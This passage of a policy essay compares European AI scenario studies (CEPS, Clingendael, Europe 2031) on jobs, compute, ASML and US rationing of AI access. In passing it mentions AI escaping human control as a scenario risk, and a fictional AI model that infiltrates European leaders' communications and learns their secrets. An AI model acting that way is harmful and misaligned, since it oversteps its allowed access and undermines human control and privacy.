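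Four macro and four micro scenarios can combine in sixteen ways, so the participants voted on which belonged together. They linked market-led research with exponential progress and automation, since competing companies want speed and lower costs. They linked government-led research with slow progress and augmentation, since governments want to avoid social disruption.

The CEPS team settled the remaining question, global coordination, by itself. It deliberately paired coordination with the harsher future and fragmentation with the gentler one, the reverse of the obvious choice, so that neither future would be a caricature. The link between coordination and mass unemployment therefore isn't something the experts found.

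### Two futures for 2045

In the high-tech future, global safety standards prevent an AI catastrophe, but companies automate most valuable work and reforms come too late for many of the people who lose their jobs. The participants couldn't explain who would earn a profit, or why anyone would invest, if AI made production almost free. They also disagreed about what to redistribute, such as money, computing power or robots, and who should do it if people trust companies more than governments. Universal basic income came up repeatedly, but nobody worked out how much to pay or where the money would come from.

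In the slower future, governments fund AI for purposes such as health and education. Countries set their own standards, and many small companies depend on public contracts. The technology improves steadily without big leaps, and one label for it was "meagre AI". Most adults still have jobs, but there are fewer white-collar jobs, and people with mid-level skills fall behind.

### Backcasting from futures nobody chose

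Backcasting, unlike forecasting, normally starts from a future that people want and works out what would have to happen first. *Preparedness in the labour market* (Nurski and Monaco, 2025) describes four steps, in which participants agree on a long-term vision, compare it with the present to find the gaps, design actions to close them, and then set priorities and dates.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. In its *An ideal vision of AI in the world of work* (2024), the EU leads in setting AI standards by 2035 and its global competitors follow. This would be a natural starting point for working backwards, though one would soon have to explain why the competitors follow, which is the old question about the Brussels effect.

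The CEPS participants instead took the two futures as given and looked for policies that would make the best of each, which they found conceptually difficult. This approach is closer to what the European Commission's EU Policy Lab calls stress-testing, in which officials check how well policies would work in different scenarios.

For the high-tech future, the participants judged tax breaks for retraining and common data standards fairly easy, stronger worker representation harder, and sharing the gains from AI hardest, although it is most needed in this future. For the slower future, they proposed public computing centres, public contracts for specialised AI companies, and AI in schools and hospitals with regular checks on whether it helps. They also suggested early retirement for older workers who can't learn the new skills, and higher taxes on the firms that gain most.

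### What Europe controls

| Future | Who has advanced AI | What Europe controls | Europe's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Rotterdam | Anyone who downloads it | How it uses open models itself, but not how others use them | Bystander |
| Fragile balance | The United States and China, with others close behind | Some companies and second-tier models | Minor contender |
| White flag festival | The United States and China | Very little, and not even its taxes on AI | Bystander |
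| CEPS, high-tech | A few large companies | Welfare, taxes and training, with some say over global standards | Struggling regulator |
| CEPS, slower | Governments and many small companies | Research budgets, public computing, public contracts and the AI Act | Regulator |

Europe has the most control in the slower CEPS future, where AI matters least. In the high-tech future, its main tool is taxation, though "White Flag Festival" gives reason to doubt that Europe could use it freely. A special tax on American developers invites retaliation from Washington, as in the Clingendael story. A tax on European firms that save money by using AI is safer, because European tax offices can reach those firms and Washington has less reason to object. The CEPS participants discussed both kinds of tax but didn't compare them in this way.

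### What the race stories leave out

*AI 2027* treats job losses mainly as a political problem for the White House. The CEPS group that studied the workplace expected demand for labour to fall in all four of its scenarios, including the slow ones. Gomes and colleagues explain that this could be especially hard on Europe because, if AI replaces workers and most of the profits leave the EU, governments have to raise income tax on those who still work or cut welfare and healthcare. Europe could lose a great deal this way even if it keeps its access to AI and no AI escapes human control.

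The evidence so far suggests that AI has had only a mild effect on employment. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment in the EU, the United States or China since 2022. Nurski and Monaco cite research showing that freelancers and people early in their careers already find less work in occupations exposed to AI. These groups are too small to change a national unemployment rate much, so both findings can be true.

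The workshops also considered what European governments can do without anyone's permission. They run or finance most hospitals, schools and courts, so they can decide whether AI replaces nurses or does their paperwork. They also fund much basic research, and the CEPS participants thought that whoever funds AI research influences how companies and public services use it. Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), whose three AI scenarios are about Europe's research and innovation system, include wider adoption among their priorities. They attribute today's uneven use of AI to fragmented markets, limited data access, skills shortages and investment gaps. Action in these areas would not stop a race between superpowers, but it affects how well Europeans live with the outcome.

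### Small panels and overtaken assumptions

A panel of 21 is normal for this kind of work; the EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism used 27 people for a 2023 workshop on AI in science. Such a group is good at finding problems that a single writer would miss, but its votes are weak evidence about the world. A minority at CEPS objected that governments could also achieve exponential progress if they pooled their resources, which is roughly what China attempts in *AI 2027*. The vote removed that possibility from the final futures. It also removed fast progress that augments workers, which the participants had considered the most hopeful scenario for work.

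Different panels can also imagine very different futures for Europe. In *What can Europe's AI-future look like?* (Beckert and Cuhls), an interview for the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, Cuhls describes five scenarios for 2040 that experts developed with European Commission representatives. Europe catches up in three of them, by inventing a new kind of AI, investing in safety after an accident, or rearming. It does not reach the front in any of the Clingendael or CEPS futures. A policy Delphi, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used to study European AI governance, seems better suited to such disagreements because it is designed to identify where experts disagree as well as where they agree.

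Both institutes also made assumptions about AI that now look dated. According to METR's figures, AI agents can now complete much longer software tasks than they could when Clingendael held its workshop. In CEPS's slow-progress scenario, AI stays at or slightly above its 2025 level, and people have to supervise it even on narrow tasks. Progress could still flatten out before 2045, but at a higher level, which would make the slower future harder on workers than the participants imagined.

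Clingendael explicitly left out AGI. This matters less for jobs, since AI in its scenarios already does a lot of office work. But it also rules out AI that escapes human control, which is the main danger in *AI 2027* and a strange omission from a study of national security.

The time horizons cause problems too. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, as Negele and colleagues think plausible, the most important decisions may be long past by 2045, and the CEPS participants weren't even sure that the EU would still exist then. Clingendael's horizon of three to five years is more useful to a minister, but a research budget that starts to grow now will produce few results before 2030. In "White Flag Festival", Europe has surrendered long before then.

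## Europe 2031 and its path to dependence

In Clingendael's "White Flag Festival", the EU gives in to an American ultimatum almost at once. Europe 2031 takes five years to reach a similar ultimatum and tries to explain how a rich continent could lose the means to refuse it. European governments do far more in this scenario than in *AI 2027*. They pass laws, spend tens of billions of euros and threaten to retaliate, but Washington does not change course.

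### Authors, form and debts

Europe 2031 appeared on 11 June 2026 with seven listed authors: Stan van Baarsen, Michiel Bakker, Judith Dada, Philip Fox, Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and Lily Stelling. Eleven days later, the German edition listed an eighth, Maximilian Negele. The journalist Tom Chivers turned their material into prose.

Juijn also co-wrote the five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, and he and Negele both helped write the RAND Europe report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. Agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The Centre's Arms Race scenario, for example, has a similar dispute over chip equipment and a similar threat to withdraw American AI.

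Most of the work was unpaid. The Arq Foundation, a think tank where Juijn and Petropoulos work, gave limited funding for expenses such as the website and translation. The Europe 2031 group took no money from the AI industry and says it has no profit motive, though some members have invested in European AI companies, which might gain from the spending the group recommends.

The group calls *AI 2027* a major inspiration and thanks its team by name. It borrowed the format, in which real events lead into a future with invented companies. Atlas is the leading American developer, Helios the European one and Zimo the Chinese one. The group left out the AI takeover. It believes there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, but wrote almost entirely about sovereignty because it thinks Europe can't reduce those risks without leverage.

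The events in Europe 2031 are real up to June 2026, and only the two main characters are invented. Caroline Dubois works on trade policy at the European Commission, and her friend Christian Vogt runs an AI company in San Francisco. The group uses the real events to make part of its case. In January 2025, Caroline's colleagues take DeepSeek R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, as proof that Europe can catch up without huge data centres. Eighteen months later, DeepSeek has a new model but too few chips to offer it widely.

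### The buy-European rule and the ransomware wave

The speculation starts in August 2026. The German chancellor comes back from San Francisco convinced that AI will keep improving, and he, the French president and the President of the Commission agree that Europe must change course. Their technical advisers want to free data centre builders from nearly all regulation, but the leaders side with their political advisers, who warn that voters dislike AI and might bring the governments down.

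In September they announce €2 billion for a non-profit laboratory, four more gigafactories and a Digital Sovereignty Regulation that requires critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. The Commission also charges an American developer with breaking the AI Act, a step the real AI Office has not publicly taken.

In the Europe 2031 scenario, Zimo releases the weights of a model in June 2027 that is about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers in 2026. Criminals lock hospitals, universities and regional governments out of their own systems. Organisations that buy only from European suppliers have the worst defences. Those that kept an American contract do better, although the best American cyberdefence models reach Europe two to six months late. The US and China then severely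 restrict the open release of frontier models, to the relief of officials in Brussels.

In its summary of Europe 2031, the group describes this as sovereignty policies backfiring. But the attacks would have happened without the regulation, and it harms only the organisations that switched early, because it has only just passed and its deadline is five years away.

The rule hurts Europe more in 2029, when the Commission looks for ways to retaliate against Washington. Excluding American companies from public contracts would once have been a serious threat, but Europe has already promised to do much of that by 2032. Strangely, nobody in the story offers to repeal the rule in exchange for better access to American models.

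The restrictions on open models do more lasting damage. In 2026, a European company that lost access to American models could have switched to a Chinese one about six months behind the frontier. By spring 2029, the best open models and the technology at Helios are both nearly two years old.

Helios does well by European standards. It stays about 18 months behind the Americans until early 2028, but AI is improving faster by then, so the same lag spans many more generations of models. In November 2028 France pays €15 billion for 17 per cent of Helios, valuing it at about €88 billion, compared with €4 trillion for Atlas in January. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, adds that Europe starts the scenario about 16 gigawatts of compute behind the United States and ends it more than 200 behind.

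### ASML gives way in 2028

By May 2028 lithography machines are the main limit on how fast the world can add compute. ASML has raised its output of EUV machines from 60 to 85 a year, still far too few. Washington fears that China will build more data centres than America once China can make its own chips, so it demands that ASML stop selling and servicing its older machines there. Chinese factories use these machines to make chips for AI, phones and laptops.

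The Dutch government refuses and asks for help. The Commission supports it, but several member states fear American retaliation. Japan and South Korea, which face similar pressure, depend on American troops and decline to join in. Washington then threatens to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it claim jurisdiction over foreign products made with American technology. ASML could lose its export privileges and its executives could face prosecution, so the Dutch give in without getting anything in return.

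Part of this dispute has already happened. According to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026), the EU told Washington on 30 November 2026 not to extend its restrictions on chip trade with China to Europe. The fictional dispute takes place about eighteen months later.

The Dutch would plausibly lose such a fight. The penalties would hurt America too, since its chips depend on ASML, but ASML would be risking its whole business. It is less plausible that the Dutch would get nothing. Washington needs every machine ASML can make in 2028, so it has good reason to keep the company and the Dutch government friendly, and a few billion dollars in compensation would be cheap. The group presumably wanted to show what happens to a country that negotiates alone.

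### Rationing by country

In April 2029, demand for AI far exceeds the supply of chips, and the US government decides who gets to use American models by putting every country into one of three tiers. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands are in Tier 1 and keep unrestricted commercial access. Tier 3 countries, such as China and Russia, get no access by default. Most of Europe is in Tier 2 with about 100 countries, and no American provider may sell more than 25 per cent of its frontier inference to all Tier 2 countries combined.

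European customers alone use nearly a quarter of American frontier inference at that point, so the cap would hardly affect them if it applied only to them. But they share it with about 80 other countries, and the group estimates that Europe's allocation would roughly halve.

Whether that is right depends on how much the other countries use, and the story doesn't give that number. Suppose Europe uses 24 per cent and providers cut every Tier 2 customer by the same proportion:

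| Use by other Tier 2 countries before the cap | All Tier 2 use before the cap | Europe's share after the cap | Cut for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| 16% | 40% | 15% | 38% |
| 26% | 50% | 12% | 50% |

For Europe's allocation to halve, the other Tier 2 countries must use slightly more than Europe does. That is possible because the tier probably includes India, Brazil and other very large countries. But if most of them are still too poor to buy much frontier AI in 2029, Europe would lose a sixth of its allocation, which would be unpleasant but unlikely to cripple its economy. The cut would also be smaller if the "European customers" in the original figure include those in Britain and the Netherlands, which are in Tier 1.

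Europe's use of AI could also grow under a cap on its share. If American capacity grew by half each year, Europeans would be using more within two years than before the cap, even if it had cut their share by 50 per cent. Customers in the United States and Tier 1 could more than triple their use in that time. Rationing would therefore harm Europe mainly by making its firms less competitive, because a law firm in Milan would have about as much AI as before while its American rival had three times as much.

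As in Juijn's argument about the AI Act, American developers lose no money by dropping European customers. But Atlas and its competitors fear losing future markets, so they privately ask the White House to soften the rule. Europe therefore still has some commercial influence in 2029. The developers don't dare to press the point publicly because they need good relations with their own government, so Washington's decision matters more to the plot than the shortage itself.

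### The vote on the trade bazooka

In the story, Europe turns to the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 EU law nicknamed the "trade bazooka". It lets the EU retaliate when another country uses trade or investment to force a change in European policy. The Commission spends four months on an assessment and concludes that the rationing is economic coercion.

It then struggles to find a useful punishment. Tariffs on American cloud services would make scarce inference even more expensive for Europeans. The Commission settles on suspending American labs' intellectual property rights in Europe and screening or blocking American takeovers. It also considers stopping ASML from supplying and servicing chip factories in Arizona, which would hurt Washington most. It isn't clear from the text whether the package that governments vote on includes this measure.

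The vote fails. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states oppose the measures, and Italy abstains.

Under the real voting rule, those seven countries couldn't have stopped the measures. A qualified majority needs 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, Ireland 5 million, Poland 37 million, the Baltic states together 6 million and Italy 59 million. That makes 125 million out of roughly 450 million, or 28 per cent. The other 20 countries have 72 per cent of the population, so they comfortably meet both thresholds.

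The mistake is easy to fix. The opponents need just over 35 per cent to block the vote, and they could reach it by adding Spain alone, or Romania, Sweden and Finland together. Germany would be another obvious candidate because it exports many cars to America. The story may also name only some of the opponents. But the scene is supposed to show how easily a few frightened governments can paralyse Europe, and doing so takes more governments than the story names.

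A successful vote might not have helped much. Neither of the main measures would have given European companies more inference, and Washington could have answered by moving the EU to Tier 3. Blocking takeovers would have protected some of the manufacturers that Atlas and other American buyers acquire in 2030.

The instrument also might not legally apply in 2029. It covers cases where a foreign government wants the EU or a member state to do something specific, or to stop doing it, whereas Washington mostly wants to keep scarce computing power for itself. The 2031 ultimatum is a much clearer case of coercion, because Europe must sign a particular agreement or lose its AI, but nobody in the story mentions the instrument then.

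### Debt, Chinese loans and the ultimatum

Europe's financial problems begin before the rationing. In 2028 its economy grows by 1.6 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for America's. American companies own most of the AI industry. European firms adopt the technology more slowly, and some of their employees let AI agents do their jobs and spend the time gardening. Labour law also makes it hard for these firms to reorganise around AI.

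Growth of 1.6 per cent would not bankrupt a country, so Europe 2031 adds further causes for its crisis. By 2030 AI systems can learn on the job, and European companies, already losing to better-equipped American rivals, stop hiring graduates. French welfare spending approaches the level of the Covid years while corporate tax revenue falls by 9 per cent. The AI boom has also pushed up interest rates around the world, and by September 2030 France spends more than 12 per cent of its budget on servicing its debt. Rating agencies downgrade Italy, Spain and Greece, and early in 2031 savers in southern Europe move their money north. This part of the scenario requires a far bigger shock to employment than any in the data so far.

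Chinese state-backed funds then lend to a Portuguese infrastructure bank, a Spanish regional government and the Greek state. By March 2031 several European governments are seriously considering closer ties with China, which has begun to mention ASML. The Pentagon considers the loss of ASML as dangerous as the spread of nuclear weapons.

The US vice president therefore offers the Dutch, German and French leaders a deal. ASML would join a Dutch-American holding company in which Washington has the controlling vote over output, customers and technology transfer. In return, Washington would invest heavily in ASML and pay every European perhaps €100 a year at first, or about €45 billion in total. When the leaders decline, Washington makes the offer public and threatens to move the whole EU to Tier 3. China threatens to restrict rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign.

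In Europe 2031, six European leaders fly to Washington but can't agree. The German chancellor and the Polish prime minister want the American deal, the Spanish prime minister prefers China, and the French president wants to refuse both. The Americans are getting advice from an AI model that has infiltrated European communications and has access to each visitor's secrets.

The story breaks off before they decide. Schaefer writes that the EU caves in, which is a reasonable guess because Caroline later says Europe "screwed up royally with ASML".

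### Which links carry the ending

| Event | Effect on Europe | Does the ultimatum need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-European rule, 2026 | Europe can no longer threaten to exclude American suppliers | No |
| Ransomware wave, 2027 | Both superpowers get a reason to restrict open models | Only as a cause of the restrictions |
| Open-weight restrictions, 2027 | European users lose their fallback | Yes |
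| Pressure on ASML, 2028 | Washington learns that Europe won't defend the company | No |
| Rationing, 2029 | Access depends on Washington's goodwill | Yes |
| Failed vote, 2029 | Washington learns that Europe won't retaliate | Probably not |
| Fiscal crisis, 2030 | China gains influence in southern Europe | Yes, as Washington's motive |

The first two essential events leave Europe dependent on American models, and the fiscal crisis gives Washington a reason to exploit that dependence. Europe's shortage of compute underlies all three. With enough chips of its own, Europe could at least run Helios's models at scale, which would weaken Washington's threat.

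The outcome then depends on which side can hold out longer. America needs ASML's machines to extend its lead, and Europe needs American AI to keep its economy running. "Europe 2031" says that Washington has gathered enough EUV machines and maintenance skills, through its Taiwanese partners, to outlast Europe, but it gives no figures for either side. This may well be true, since chip factories keep producing after deliveries stop, while a bank that loses its AI agents is in trouble the same day. But the machines also need spare parts, and ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers. If the factories could last two years without ASML and Europe only two months without AI, Europe would have to give in. If a lack of parts started to close factories within six months, the two sides would be much more evenly matched.

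The 2028 episode also makes the ultimatum harder to explain. Washington has already shown that it can dictate what ASML sells to China without controlling the company, by threatening it with penalties under American law. The same threat would cover EUV machines. The best explanation is that penalties work only while ASML fears losing its American business, and a Europe in debt to Beijing might one day risk that loss.

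Beijing's behaviour is odd too. It has courted Europe for two years and would gain more than anyone if the Dutch refused to sign, yet when several European governments ask it for a counter-offer, it threatens them. China would have given up little by making a generous offer, and doing so could have split the Europeans further. It would also have given Europe a fourth option, which was to use each superpower's offer to get better terms from the other.

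### The branch that disappeared

An earlier version of Europe 2031 was online in May 2026, a few weeks before publication. Its plot was much the same, but Caroline was called Florence and the companies were Prometheus, Lumos and Phoenix. Like *AI 2027*, this version had two branches, which split at the Strasbourg summit of September 2026. In "The Drift", the leaders give the speech that their political advisers wrote, and events lead to the ultimatum. In "The Fight", they give the technical advisers' speech.

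"The Fight" consisted of only a few introductory sentences, with no events after them. In these sentences, the German and French leaders drop the slogans and speak grimly. The branch was meant to follow a serious strategy for building frontier capability in Europe, including the political sacrifices it would require. The technical advisers had asked for widespread deregulation and a huge mobilisation of capital, mainly for data centres and chips. The next chapter was the same epilogue as in the published version, in which the heroine looks back on Europe's failure from New Mexico in 2034.

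The published story follows "The Drift" alone, and the group has given no reason for the change. The change makes the story less useful as a test of policy, because readers can't compare the two Europes step by step. Instead, Caroline asserts in the epilogue that 15 or 20 per cent of the world's compute would have deterred Washington.

She also makes the best argument against her own plan, which is that leaders who forced through such unpopular measures might have lost office to populists, who would have reversed them and perhaps left Europe worse off. She isn't sure the leaders should have tried, though later in the same conversation she blames them for lacking courage. A finished version of "The Fight" would have had to address this objection.

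In May, the cap on Tier 2 was 15 per cent and about 30 countries shared it. Europe's allocation roughly halved, as it does in the published version. For Europe's allocation to halve under the May cap, the other countries would have needed to use only about 6 per cent of American inference, compared with 26 per cent under the published rule. The published cap sounds milder, but the result now depends on assuming that countries outside Europe use much more American inference.

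The May version was also more precise about Lumos, Europe's own developer. Lumos fell from 13 to 16 months behind the frontier between January and November 2028, so it took ten months to make the progress the American leader had made in seven. AI agents more than doubled the speed of algorithmic progress in the American laboratories but raised it by only a fifth at Lumos, which had fewer chips and couldn't use the best American models for its own research. This explains why money alone doesn't close the gap better than anything in the published text.

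Other changes improved the story. In May, the Commission's planned retaliation included tariffs on American cloud services, and nobody objected that European businesses would end up paying them. The Netherlands also moved up to Tier 1 in the published version, which gives its government a good reason to vote against retaliation.

### Reception in Brussels and beyond

The story spread quickly on social media and, according to Schaefer, was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles. It drew more attention when the US government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest model two days after publication. Juijn thinks the story expressed a frustration with Brussels that many people already felt but did not say openly.

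Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank Interface, recognised the European habit of assuming its own system is better than America's. She thought people in the policy debate dismissed competition at the frontier too quickly, without admitting how big a gamble that was. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe thought the portrait of the Commission was unfair. He told Schaefer that its officials may not be engineers but understand the technology well.

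Verdi may be right, but better-informed officials wouldn't have changed the plot. By August 2026 the chancellor, the French president and the President of the Commission all understand what is coming, and they choose the weaker package because they fear their voters.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute complained that the story leaves out European successes, such as the Code of Practice and progress towards a single legal framework for companies across the EU. The legal framework is the more serious omission, because fragmented national rules are one reason European firms fall behind in the story. The Code would matter less, since it binds developers but the rationing comes from the US government.

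The forum reply *Europe 2031 a response and call for open ended inquiry* questions whether staying out of both camps is purely a weakness. It suggests that middle powers often do well when two larger ones compete, because both sides want their support. Caroline takes the opposite view and tells a European leader in 2031 that refusing to choose only looks like keeping options open. She is probably right by then, since both superpowers are threatening Europe at once. The reply's argument would have been much stronger in 2028 or 2029, when China was courting Europe and the United States still needed every machine ASML could build.

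There is less evidence of what national governments thought, although the story was available in other languages. The Austrian magazine News carried a German text, Chivers' *Europe2031* (2026), in July, and a Dutch edition was available by late August. Dada, who promoted Europe 2031 in her newsletter, wrote that working out what real leverage would take had barely begun. Much of the criticism in Brussels was about the group's own proposal to fill Europe with data centres, even if Americans own them.

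## The compute plan in Europe 2031 and the case against it

The Europe 2031 group published five recommendations alongside its story. It wants European governments to:

1. bring tens of gigawatts of compute onto European soil, and strengthen the energy and chip supply behind it, through special economic zones, faster permits and partnerships with American providers;
2. form a small coalition of middle powers that bargains jointly for access to frontier AI or for safer models;
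3. let firms reorganise around AI more easily, while paying for retraining and income support for displaced workers, as Denmark does;
4. build on European strengths in robotics and industrial AI, partly by screening foreign takeovers;
5. offer voters a positive picture of what AI can do for society.

Sovereignty in AI usually means being able to manage without foreign suppliers. Europe 2031 argues that Europe is too far behind for that and should instead make itself indispensable, so that anyone who cut it off would suffer serious harm. ASML already gives the Dutch some of that leverage. Hosting a large share of the world's AI data centres would give Europe more, even if American companies owned many of them.

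In the epilogue, Caroline gives two reasons for wanting 15 or 20 per cent of the world's compute. It would have been enough to serve most European customers, and the threat of losing it would have restrained Washington.

The arithmetic behind her first reason is sound. In the story's 2029, American firms operate 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and sell nearly a quarter of their frontier inference to Europeans. If those firms used every chip for inference, serving Europeans would take about 17 per cent of the world's compute. They also use many chips for training and research, so 15 per cent should be enough, provided the owners keep running their models for Europeans, which is what most of the dispute is about.

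### From 2 to 55 gigawatts

In the group's better future, Europe hosts 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031. (The EU's envoy for industrial AI has since proposed the same share of computing capacity for 2030, EUbusiness reported in November 2026.) In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, the technology policy analyst Frederike Kaltheuner (2026) converts this share into gigawatts (GW). Fifteen per cent of about 370 GW is 55 GW. Running that continuously would take about 480 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024.

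Her arithmetic is right, but Europe would build some of this capacity anyway. Europe 2031 projects almost 21 GW by 2031 without a policy change, based on its database of announced sites. The equipment costs below use Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

| | End of 2026 | 2031, current policy | 2031, with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI compute | 2 GW | 21 GW | 55 GW |
| Average growth per year | | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
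| Electricity, if run continuously | 18 TWh | 184 TWh | 482 TWh |
| Equipment for the added capacity | | $0.7 trillion | $2 trillion |

The plan itself therefore accounts for about 34 GW of capacity, 300 TWh of electricity and $1.3 trillion of equipment. European capacity would have to nearly double every year for five years, while the group expects growth in the rest of the world to slow.

Europe also seems to start from a lower share than the 5 per cent the group assumes. At the group's estimate of current growth, about 2.2-fold a year, the world's 30 GW at the start of 2026 would become roughly 66 GW by December. Two gigawatts would be 3 per cent of that total.

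Even without the plan, the group expects Europe's share to peak at 8 per cent in 2028. If world growth slows steadily, that share would be between 9 and 16 GW, up from 2 GW at most two years earlier. The group admits that companies may never build some of the sites they have announced, and the jump in capacity looks like the most optimistic part of its forecast.

Consultants expect a much smaller AI industry than *Europe 2031*, whose figures imply roughly 300 GW of AI compute in 2030. In *Sovereign AI*, Schaubroeck (2026) gives McKinsey's central projection for that year as about 220 GW for all data centres, with AI responsible for about 70 per cent, or 154 GW. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) projects about 210 GW for AI, nearly 60 per cent of a total of almost 350 GW, and only in 2035.

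This greatly affects the cost of the plan. If McKinsey is right, 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2030 would be 23 GW, hardly more than the group already expects Europe to have in 2031. The same share would presumably bring similar leverage for less than half the electricity. Kaltheuner's figure of 480 TWh is right for the group's scenario, but that scenario is at the high end of the forecasts.

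Even 23 GW would be hard to build. All of Europe's data centres, including those not used for AI, had about 10 GW of capacity in 2024, according to a McKinsey estimate in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe*. Frankfurt, one of the largest markets, had about 1.2 GW at the end of 2025, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It also found that land, water, power and grid connections limit the EU's expansion more than money or hardware. Large sites take years to build, so the group expects most of the extra capacity to open in 2030 and 2031, which would mean adding about 28 times Frankfurt's capacity in two years.

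Europe's share of the world's data centre capacity also fell from more than a quarter in 2015 to 15 per cent in 2024, according to the IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). Roland Berger expects it to fall to about 10 per cent by 2030, according to Data Centre Review's *Europe’s share of global data centre capacity set to fall by 2030*. The plan would have to reverse this decline in the fastest-growing part of the market.

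Money is the main reason for involving American companies. The EU hopes to attract €200 billion for data centres by 2036, while Roland Berger estimates that the largest cloud companies will invest nearly $750 billion in 2026 alone. In the epilogue, Caroline thinks these companies mostly needed speed, and proposes cutting permit times from two years to three months. Daan Juijn, a co-author of Europe 2031, told Science|Business that he would prefer European owners and sustainable power, but no longer considers that feasible. He sees the partnerships as a temporary solution while Europe builds its own cloud industry.

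### Is access to the frontier worth the price?

Kaltheuner shares the group's frustration with slow European policy. Her main complaint is that the story covers only the mistake of ignoring a real danger and leaves out the mistake of spending heavily on a danger that turns out to be much smaller.

In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, the policy analyst Max von Thun tells a short story of his own, partly to show that storytelling like that of *Europe 2031* can support the opposite policy. In his story, by March 2031 Europe has gone deep into debt to subsidise American data centres, the AI bubble has burst and many of the buildings stand idle. The United States then invades Greenland and switches off Europe's cloud services when Europe retaliates.

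Kaltheuner lists several things that must all be true for the plan to succeed. One is that AI spreads through the whole economy within years, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute. She calls this "frictionless" adoption, which doesn't quite match the scenario, where European firms adopt AI slowly and suffer because American ones are faster. Europe 2031 does depend on a large difference in speed between the two continents, and that is still a strong assumption, since American companies also have managers, lawyers and old software.

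Her most important question is how much of the value European users would keep. Suppose a frontier model saves a German insurer €100 on a task and costs €60, while a slightly older open model saves €85 and costs €10. The insurer keeps €40 with the frontier model and €75 with the open one, so it would lose nothing if Washington cut off the frontier model.

Europe 2031 answers with an example of competition, in which a law firm in Milan loses business to an American rival that has better AI. But the rival faces similar prices, and it too would choose the cheaper model unless clients paid enough extra for the better work. Frontier models probably matter most where the second-best model is nearly worthless, for example in defending a hospital's network against attackers with a newer model. For most insurance claims, Kaltheuner's objection seems stronger.

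She also considers a future in which models become interchangeable. Their price would fall towards the cost of running them, and the profits would go to chipmakers, ASML and the owners of large data centres. Europe would have little reason to make concessions for access to a particular model. But it would have reason to own compute, rather than to have less of it. Europe would do worst if it supplied the land and electricity while American companies owned the machines.

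Alternatively, AI companies could keep their profits by building "digital workers" so deep into their customers' operations that the customers can't afford to remove them. If Europe had followed the group's advice, the whole continent would then be locked in to those companies.

If the boom ended and data centres sat idle, who bore the loss would depend on who had financed them. If Amazon had used its own money, its shareholders would take most of the loss. But Europe 2031 calls for both public and private capital, on a scale Europe has never attempted in peacetime, and doesn't specify how much of each. About two thirds of Epoch AI's cost estimate is for servers and networks, which lose value quickly, while a grid connection would remain useful to a factory. Governments that paid for power lines and left the chips to private investors would be much less exposed to losses.

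Kaltheuner doesn't think a crash would rescue European developers either, because large American technology companies are the most likely to survive one.

Kaltheuner and von Thun misrepresent the group in one respect, writing as if it wanted Europe to give up on building advanced models. Juijn supports ambitious research into new kinds of AI, such as the "world models" that could help robots understand their surroundings, but he doesn't want Europe to rely on it. Kaltheuner has a better objection to the robotics plan, which is that many European robotics companies would depend on a competitor. They would run on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon already operates more than a million industrial robots.

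### A faster race and more powerful companies

Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies foreign policy, worries that readers will take one contestable strategy for the only sensible one. In her July 2026 forum reply to *Europe 2031*, she lists assumptions that she thinks the story hides:

- Data centres make the EU more independent, even though the leading AI companies stay in the United States.
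- Building them doesn't speed up the development of dangerous AI, or the extra speed doesn't matter.
- Physical assets are the only reliable source of power.
- The conflict is between countries, not between a few very powerful companies and everyone else.

A defender of the story replied that it was meant as a fire alarm, to get people to act, rather than as a fire-safety report, and that it had arguably produced more debate, not less. The group published its compute forecast with a spreadsheet and a discussion of weaknesses, so it did not hide its main numbers. But neither the forecast nor the story gives evidence that 15 per cent of the world's compute would be enough to change what Washington does. The forecast just asserts that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share, and Caroline says much the same in the epilogue. Weiler accepts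 that stories can inspire action but says badly directed action can be worse than none.

The group's forecast partly counters her point about the race. The world's factories already make AI chips nearly as fast as they can, so a data centre in France would use chips that would otherwise go elsewhere. The group expects Europe's gain to reduce the American share by about 9 percentage points and China's by about 1.5. If that is right, the plan would change who has the chips without speeding up the race.

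But Caroline's sales pitch is speed, and she says that opening one data centre a month earlier was worth billions to American companies. If chips sit in warehouses because American sites lack electricity, European sites with quick grid connections would put them to work sooner and increase the world's working compute. The group concedes in a footnote that this could happen, but isn't sure that European sites would be faster. Weiler's worry is therefore reasonable if power is the main bottleneck, but much weaker if chips are.

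The group left most AI risks out of its story because it thinks Europe can do little about them without leverage. Europe 2031's *About* (2026) adds that a stronger Europe would make the transition safer. The defender made a similar point about corporate power, arguing that a Europe that depends entirely on a few foreign companies is itself a case of extreme concentration, which leverage would help to prevent.

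Weiler replied that the means affect the end, because governments that need American companies to build quickly will be tempted to relax environmental, labour and AI rules, and may then lack the strength to restore them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute also told Schaefer that Europe shouldn't copy the American model of huge data centres and autonomous systems, because of the consequences for safety. The group could partly answer this by attaching safety conditions to each building permit. Its recommendations include European jurisdiction and guaranteed access in return for the partnerships, but no safety measures at the sites.

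### Law, power switches and model weights

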